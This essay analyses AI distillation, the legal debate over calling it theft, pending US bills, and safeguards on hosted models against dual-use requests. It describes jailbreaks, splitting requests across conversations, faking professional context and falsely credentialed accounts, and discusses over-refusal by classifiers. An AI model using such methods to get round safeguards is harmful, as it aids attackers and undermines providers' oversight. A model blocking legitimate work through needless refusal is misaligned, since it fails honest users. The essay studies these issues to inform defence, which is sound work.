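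Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its latest defences had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. It called the evidence early, and it cannot count distillers it has not detected. Even a real reduction of 99% might leave a determined company with plenty of data. Applied to the 16 million exchanges reported in February, it would leave 160,000, slightly more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. However, losing that much data would hinder a distiller trying to copy a broad range of skills.

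The defences also have drawbacks, which 许 describes. Anthropic's restrictions on the use of stored reasoning forced some developers to update their software. Its filter for attempts to extract reasoning blocks fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests, but a service that handled 100 million harmless requests a day could block up to 100,000 of them. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests, so honest customers sometimes pay for an answer they don't get.

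Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue by acting against distillers, who had been paying for trillions of tokens. A provider that does nothing to stop them keeps that revenue. Distillers can also move to whichever provider has the weakest defences, so one company's efforts protect its own model much better than they slow the distillers.

### Whether distillation is theft

US officials and companies often describe unauthorised distillation as theft. According to an April 2026 White House memo quoted by ASIS International, coordinated campaigns "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models". Sokhansanj considers what kinds of property a distiller might be stealing, and objects to the word "theft" because a distiller does not take the model's parameters or source code.

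Copyright does not cover a model's answers, because US law requires a human author. Distillation does not by itself copy a patented method. Trade-secret law protects information that its owner makes a reasonable effort to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. Sokhansanj thinks the best argument for a trade-secret claim is that thousands of coordinated accounts can learn more than any normal customer could. A US appeals court allowed such a claim over the mass copying of insurance quotes, but that case also involved a private database and allegations of copied code.

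Sokhansanj accepted that the case would be different if distillers were getting full reasoning traces, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. Two months later, OpenAI published an account of a campaign to extract its hidden reasoning. Providers try to keep these traces secret, so a trade-secret claim over them looks stronger than one over ordinary answers.

The US law against computer intrusion, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, may fit better. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaking a provider's terms of service has generally not been enough to violate it. But someone who returns under a false name after the provider has cut off access might well violate it. The offence would then be getting around the ban, whether or not the person trained a model.

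AI companies' own practices also weaken the case for calling distillation theft. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distill one another's models. US developers trained their models on the work of writers and artists, many of whom are now suing them for doing so without permission or payment. The companies can reply that they did not open thousands of false accounts to get that work. That difference is real, but it again concerns how the copier got access, not whether training on someone else's output is wrong.

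A broad ban on distillation would also affect people who have deceived nobody. Sokhansanj cites Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, as saying that distillation helps people train smaller models, many of them open. Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, has called legitimate distillation a vital part of creating open models. The Frontier Model Forum accepts distillation when it is authorised, either within a company or under a licence that permits it, and calls covert distillation adversarial. The Forum's members own the leading models, so under this rule they would largely decide who may distil them.

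### Bills in Congress

The main proposal in the United States is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved without opposition in April 2026. It would create a public list of companies that carry out distillation attacks and allow sanctions against them. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes several objections. The bill's definition relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which differ between companies and can change at any time. A company could also be listed based largely on its competitors' claims. Critics want the law to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation.

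The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. Sponsors from both parties introduced a narrower bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, in October. It would have the US standards agency, NIST, write voluntary guidance for AI companies on preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to Johnson, NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

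The government could punish foreign companies without a new law by adding them to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not added any companies over distillation by mid-October. Zhipu was already on the list, and the accusations against it suggest that the listing did little to keep it away from American models. Schneier's objection to national copyright laws also applies here, because the accused companies are outside the country whose laws they would be breaking.

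The US government has more control over chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences when Chinese companies rent large amounts of computing power from overseas data centres with advanced US chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that wider use of distillation could undercut such restrictions, because developers can draw on the abilities of their American rivals. Anthropic argues that distillation makes the restrictions more useful, because distilling on a large scale also needs advanced chips. Both claims can be true, since a distiller avoids much of the computing that the teacher's developer used to find good answers but still has to train the student.

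## Harmful use of answers that legitimate users need

A studio has to show the whole film to everyone who buys it, but the provider of a hosted AI model can refuse a request and still have a product, because customers can use the model for many other things. Premise 2, that the output must leave the protected path, is therefore much weaker for a hosted model than for a film. Users can copy any answer they receive, but the provider decides which answers to send. However, the provider often cannot tell who will use an answer to do harm, and many people who ask have good reasons to want it.

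### The power to refuse

The provider also keeps control after the sale. It sees every request, and it can look for patterns across weeks of use, close an account, and change a safeguard for every customer at once. The body that licensed DVD players could do nothing comparable once programmers had all its player keys.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company gave different users different levels of access to the same model. On 9 June it released two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of their report, it applied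 export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so on 12 June it cut off all users' access to both.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July after being withdrawn for nearly three weeks. It came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic says that in more than 99% of cases the classifier stops the technique that Amazon reported. A film studio could not make a similar repair, because it could not take a film back from everyone who had bought it.

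The repair made the product slightly worse because, according to Anthropic, the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. This matters little to someone fixing a web page, but more to a security engineer who is paying for the stronger model because the weaker one missed something.

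### Requests with two uses

Refusing a request does little harm when hardly anyone has a legitimate use for the answer. It does much more harm when the request is dual-use, meaning that the answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Dual-use requests are common in computer security. Scale Labs, which examined 2,390 real interactions from a college cyber-defence competition, points out that defenders analyse malware, study exploits and scan their own networks for weaknesses. They use the same tools and vocabulary as attackers, so a single prompt rarely shows which side the user is on.

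After the relaunch, Anthropic published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block until better controls can limit access to "known good actors" |
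| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, studying how a piece of malware works | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, lose most from this policy because nearly everything they do is high-risk dual use. Anthropic accepts that their work is legitimate and differs from a crime only in who does it and with whose permission, but testers can't prove their identity or permission in a prompt.

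Even the prohibited category includes techniques that defenders use regularly, such as avoiding detection by security software. Anthropic blocks them because they help attackers far more than defenders. It also blocks many requests that it believes are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin stops more attackers but also blocks more honest customers.

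A better classifier would make that choice easier, but classifiers may be worse at judging harm than their scores suggest. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports tests of probes, detectors that read a model's internal activity, on three families of small language models. The probes blocked about 96 to 98% of the attacks in one selected set, but they also blocked 60 to 68% of the prompts in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal in which many requests sound dangerous but are harmless. Given one harmful and one harmless request from different collections, the probes ranked the harmful one as riskier more than 99% of the time. On the full set of pairs matched to look alike, they did so only 59 to 69% of the time (guessing would score 50%), because they had mostly learned to recognise risky topics.

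Segal, Linder and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that broad bans on security topics obstruct legitimate defenders, yet attackers can easily get around them by disguising a request or splitting it up.

A model could instead adjust its answer to the user's purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models do this, using 115 sets of prompts. Each set contained harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of one task. An AI grader scored each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, and any unsafe response counted as zero. The models averaged 0.42, and the best, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56. A perfect score was not possible, because a model can give little safe help with a malicious request. But the group still averaged only 0.44 when Uppaal and colleagues left out the malicious prompts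 and took the lower of the other two scores in each set.

They also found that answering a risky question in general terms was not reliably safe, because even a general answer can reveal a weak point or a mechanism. Models did much better when they switched to a safer task and helped with that in detail, such as securing a system instead of explaining how its defences could fail. This helps customers who would be satisfied with the safer task, but a penetration tester needs the original one.

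A model with a perfect score on this test could still help malicious users. The prompts differ in the purpose that the user states or implies, so a malicious user can read the harmless version and send it.

### Evidence that an attacker can copy

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (Wu and colleagues, July 2026) examines that gap. A safeguard must decide whether to answer before anyone knows how the user will use the answer. The paper therefore separates the capability that an answer provides from the evidence about what the user will do with it. That evidence might include the wording of the request and the preceding conversation, and it is copyable if an attacker can imitate all of it. Wu and colleagues derive a minimum for the help attackers can get in the worst case if the provider keeps giving useful answers. As long as the evidence is copyable,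 weighing it more cleverly cannot reduce that worst-case help below the minimum.

A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose a safeguard answers a dual-use request with probability a(e), where e is the evidence that comes with it. Legitimate users arrive with different kinds of evidence, and G, the share of them who get an answer, is the average of a(e) over those users. An attacker who can copy any of that evidence will choose the kind with the highest a(e). Since a maximum cannot be lower than an average, the attacker's chance of an answer, B, satisfies

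B ≥ G.

If good and bad users send identical requests and the provider answers a random 80% of them, it serves 80% of each group. Answering only 10% would protect the public better, but nine in ten legitimate users would get no answer.

Using context to decide which requests to answer can make matters worse. Suppose the provider answers 95% of requests that come with a convincing professional explanation and 50% of those that come without one. If half of legitimate users explain themselves, legitimate users get answers 72.5% of the time on average. An attacker who knows the rule always supplies a false explanation and gets answers 95% of the time, more often than the average legitimate user.

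Wu and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot offer useful capability, reliable safety and open access all at once. The two versions of Anthropic's model fit this trilemma well. Fable 5 is open to the public but refuses much of the work that security professionals do. Mythos 5 does more of that work, but only for selected organisations. A third version, open to all and without the safeguards, would lack reliable safety.

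A credential helps because an attacker cannot produce one just by typing. Suppose 90% of good users and 5% of bad ones can obtain it. A provider that answers only those who hold it serves more good users and fewer bad ones than a provider that answers 80% of everyone. Among a million people of whom 1,000 mean harm, the number of bad users who get an answer falls from 800 to 50, while almost 100,000 more good users get one.

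The provider might also want to help good users who have no credential. If it answers 20% of the people without one, the share of good users it serves rises from 90% to 92%, but the share of bad users it serves rises from 5% to 24%. Most people without a credential are good users, because good users far outnumber bad ones. But the group includes nearly all the bad users and only a tenth of the good ones, so answering more people in it helps bad users disproportionately.

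A credential must be hard to copy and must help predict what its holder will do. A certificate that proved only that its holder had paid a fee would be useless if attackers could pay too. Wu and colleagues distinguish the condition for a credential to improve the safeguard from the stronger condition for it to eliminate the floor. In the simplified version, the floor disappears only if no bad user can get a credential or borrow someone else's, a standard that no real identity check meets.

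### How far the result reaches

The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it assumes an attacker who can copy all evidence of legitimacy without effort or expense. That assumption is less secure, because copying evidence can take time or money, and many real attackers are less diligent or less skilled. An attacker could make an account look like a security firm's by building up a year of innocent use, but would have to spend that year or buy the account from someone who had. The resellers behind the distillation campaigns show that false accounts are available in bulk, though an account with a convincing history costs more than a login alone.

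The result also depends on the same answer being useful to both legitimate users and attackers. The provider can often choose an answer that helps one more than the other. Fable 5's classifiers allow the model to repair simple or known flaws but block it from writing exploits automatically. An attacker can learn something from a repair, but still has to write the exploit. The assumption holds best where the legitimate and harmful tasks are the same act, as when a penetration tester breaks into a network.

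A provider can still act after it sends an answer. Anthropic reviews patterns of use afterwards, which may give it evidence of misuse that it did not have when it decided to answer. Closing the account can then prevent most of the harm if the user's task takes weeks, but it is too late if the user has already received a single dangerous answer.

Finally, an answer matters less if the attacker could have got it elsewhere. Anthropic tested several less capable models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that many of them could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If an attacker who is refused gets the same answer from another model, the refusal protects nobody but still inconveniences honest customers.

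### Judging the answer instead of the user

A provider that cannot tell whether a user is legitimate might instead check whether the text is harmful. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a paper on censoring the output of language models, shows that this has limits too. Whether text is harmful can depend on its meaning, and for a computer program that includes what the program does when it runs. Rice's theorem, a result about computation, shows that no general procedure can always determine this from the program's text. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Antivirus software faces much the same difficulty, and people still find it useful.

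The more serious objection in practice is that a user can ask for several harmless things in separate conversations and combine them into something the provider would have refused to supply whole. A filter that checks one answer at a time will correctly pass each one. The user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to fit them together, so this method helps experts more than beginners. A provider can look for suspicious combinations across an account's history, but the user can spread the requests over several accounts or several companies.

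*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that if certain cryptographic puzzles exist, then for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can distinguish every harmful prompt from harmless ones.

These results all rule out a guarantee that a filter will work, but they don't establish how often a good filter fails or how much effort an attacker needs to make it fail, which are the things a provider most needs to know.

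### What it costs to get past a safeguard

The best-known figures are in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release. The report covers two years of tests. The institute's experts found universal jailbreaks, prompting techniques that override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. But the jailbreaks were taking longer to find. For requests about biological misuse, finding one took minutes in one leading system and several hours, about 40 times as long, in another released six months later.

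A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to break will not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group, but it will stop many people without such an expert. The comparison covers only two systems and one kind of request, and the institute notes that safeguards vary considerably between models. Expert hours may be a poor measure of difficulty in future, because in February 2026 the institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

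In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a comparison of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, under identical test conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for less than $300, while FAR.AI did not reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The organisation's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reported a hundredfold difference between the models' safeguards.

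This is good evidence that careful engineering makes hosted safeguards much harder to defeat. It is less reassuring about public safety, because an attacker can choose which model to attack. If two models would be equally useful for an attack and one costs $300 to jailbreak, stronger safeguards on the other make little difference. FAR.AI draws the same conclusion and proposes a minimum standard of defences that at least one developer already uses. Such a standard would help most if every company with highly capable models adopted it.

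In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that users had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks within days of its release. Schneier had made a similar observation about copy protection 25 years earlier. Anthropic replied to such reports that the known jailbreaks were minor. It said they got the model to answer requests that the safety margin blocked as a precaution, but did not unlock the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June.

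Schneier is right that people got past the restriction, but for the reason Anthropic gave, this matters less than it did for DVDs. Anyone who defeated a DVD's protection got the whole film, whereas someone who defeats a safeguard on a hosted model may get only one narrow kind of blocked answer. Anthropic was judging its own product, but US government testers examined its old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

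A study of beginners is harder to reconcile with the claim that safeguards work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how well people with little training did on computer-based biology tasks. Access to language models improved their performance substantially, often to expert level or beyond, and the models' safeguards did not meaningfully hold them back. Because the tasks were dual-use, the providers may have chosen to allow many of them. In that case, the result reflects what the providers allowed more than how hard their safeguards are to bypass. But beginners who can get answers without special effort don't need a jailbreak, so the difficulty or expense of getting one does not deter them.

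The same study found that outright refusals were often less effective than plausible but wrong answers, which left people confident and sent them in unproductive directions. Giving wrong answers as a general policy would be dangerous, because an honest researcher might use one in an experiment. After a refusal, the researcher would know to look elsewhere. The provider would need to be nearly certain that the user meant harm, and in that case it could close the account instead.

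Hosted safeguards may not be the main obstacle for the most capable attackers. A July 2026 policy draft on Eric Rescorla's site Educated Guesswork calls them "modestly effective" and argues that sophisticated users can switch to open-weight models and remove their safeguards. This objection is weaker when the best hosted model is well ahead of the best open-weight one. The UK institute estimated the gap at four to eight months in late 2025, so a refusal by the leading model may delay these attackers by only that long.

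### Whether one success reaches everyone

For films, premise 4 was that one captured copy can reach everyone. A hosted model produces several things that might spread, and some spread much better than others.

Written instructions spread as easily as a film, take up far less space, and lose nothing when copied. If one person in a million gets a complete and correct set out of a model, everyone else can read it without defeating any safeguard. A user who gets a model to write a working attack tool can also give it to people who have never used the model, just as Johansen gave DeCSS to people who knew nothing about ciphers.

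Tailored help is different because it depends on the user's own situation. Someone whose experiment has failed needs to know what went wrong with it, and a conversation about another person's experiment may be no use. The UK institute has found that the best models are up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory work. It also found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. For instance, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with AI would have. Someone could post the finished plan online, but a reader who ran into problems with it would still need help specific to their own attempt.

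Unlike a film pirate, who needs to succeed only once, an attacker who needs many answers gives the provider repeated chances to intervene. Suppose the provider's filter blocks 99% of an attacker's requests, and the provider closes an account the first time it blocks a request. The attacker would then need about 99 accounts on average to get one answer, and about 4,950 to get 50.

The calculation makes the provider's position look better than it is, for two reasons. It treats each attempt as independent, whereas a reliable jailbreak would get every request through. Also, a provider that deliberately blocks many harmless requests cannot close accounts after a single block without losing many honest customers.

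Jailbreaks themselves can also spread, which is the closest parallel to Schneier's second law, that an expert can write a program that lets everyone else repeat a break. Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks used for cyberattacks, and two of its four scores concern how quickly a jailbreak could cause trouble. One is discoverability, which is highest if anyone can find the method online and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. The other rises as the method becomes easier to turn into a working attack. The remaining two scores measure how much the method adds to an attacker's existing tools and how many tasks it works on.

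A published jailbreak works only until the provider blocks it, and the provider can read the same website as the attackers. The technique in Amazon's report stopped working in almost every case within three weeks, whereas DeCSS still opens a DVD from 1999. A widely shared jailbreak may therefore not last long, while one that a small group keeps to itself could last much longer if monitoring does not detect it.

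The harm from a leaked answer can also fade. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before any other tool could would have given an attacker something very valuable, but finding it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it. Software companies can repair a flaw once they know about it, so a leak helps defenders as well as attackers. Nobody can patch the human body this way, so dangerous biological instructions may stay dangerous for decades. Premise 4 is therefore a much greater worry in biology than the need for tailored help might suggest, since a single leaked document could permanently remove part of the difficulty.

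### Access for verified users

If the evidence in a conversation can be copied, a provider can look for evidence outside the conversation. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a system that checks users' credentials. The provider publishes a list of risk categories, such as advanced virology, and the credentials each one requires. A classifier decides whether the answer the model is writing falls into one of these categories. If it does, the system stops the answer unless the user has the required credentials.

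Wybitul suggests starting with two tiers. Everyday questions and ordinary programming would need no verification. Users asking about advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis or advanced cybersecurity would have to confirm their link to an institution through a work email address and a representative who vouches for them. The system would refuse clearly harmful requests from any user. In borderline cases, it would continue the answer but keep a more detailed record for later review.

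This scheme makes classification easier. The classifier only has to detect whether the subject is advanced virology, not whether the user is a virologist or a terrorist, and the probes in *The Entanglement Wall* recognised topics well. The scheme also makes harmless pieces of information harder to collect, because users without the credential cannot get the specialised ones. But many useful pieces are in undergraduate textbooks, so the provider must either demand credentials from students or let those pieces through.

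Wybitul also proposes building the classifier into the model. During training, specialised knowledge would go into a small separate module, which the model would learn to switch on whenever it needed that knowledge. Switching it on would trigger a credential check, so an attacker could not rely on a filter being weaker than the model. The design is theoretical. Researchers had created such modules only in smaller models, and a model might learn the same facts outside the module.

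Anthropic already has a cruder arrangement for Mythos 5. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gives organisations it has chosen a version with fewer safeguards for defensive work. After the suspension in June, some US organisations regained access first, with government approval, while Anthropic negotiated to include more American and foreign partners. In February 2026, OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which let users who verified their identity do more security work with its models.

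These programmes reverse the film industry's approach. Cookson's studios trusted the playing equipment because they could not trust millions of anonymous customers. A provider that checks identities trusts particular people and can hold them accountable, roughly like a company that sends a confidential report to twelve directors. Each person added to the list increases the risk, since they might lend an account, lose a password or turn out to be dishonest. Monitoring has to continue after the identity check, because a stolen credential is especially useful to an attacker if the provider relaxes its other safeguards for credential holders.

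Verification also reduces honest users' privacy, because people who need advanced answers must reveal who they are and the provider keeps a record of what they asked. A security researcher may not want a company to know which product's flaws they are investigating, and a journalist may have stronger reasons for staying anonymous. Wybitul proposes that third parties carry out the checks. They could confirm that a user qualifies without giving the provider the user's name, which would protect privacy but make it harder to trace someone who misused the access.

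Exclusion is the harder problem to solve. Someone at a large university can easily get a work email address, but an independent security researcher can't, even one with a better record than most employees. Wybitul lists unequal access among the proposal's drawbacks and expects better verification to reduce it. But verifying people without an institution requires other evidence of trustworthiness, such as references or a history of reporting flaws responsibly, and someone has to judge that evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic had no comparable evidence of its customers' nationality, and every customer worldwide lost access because some were not US nationals.
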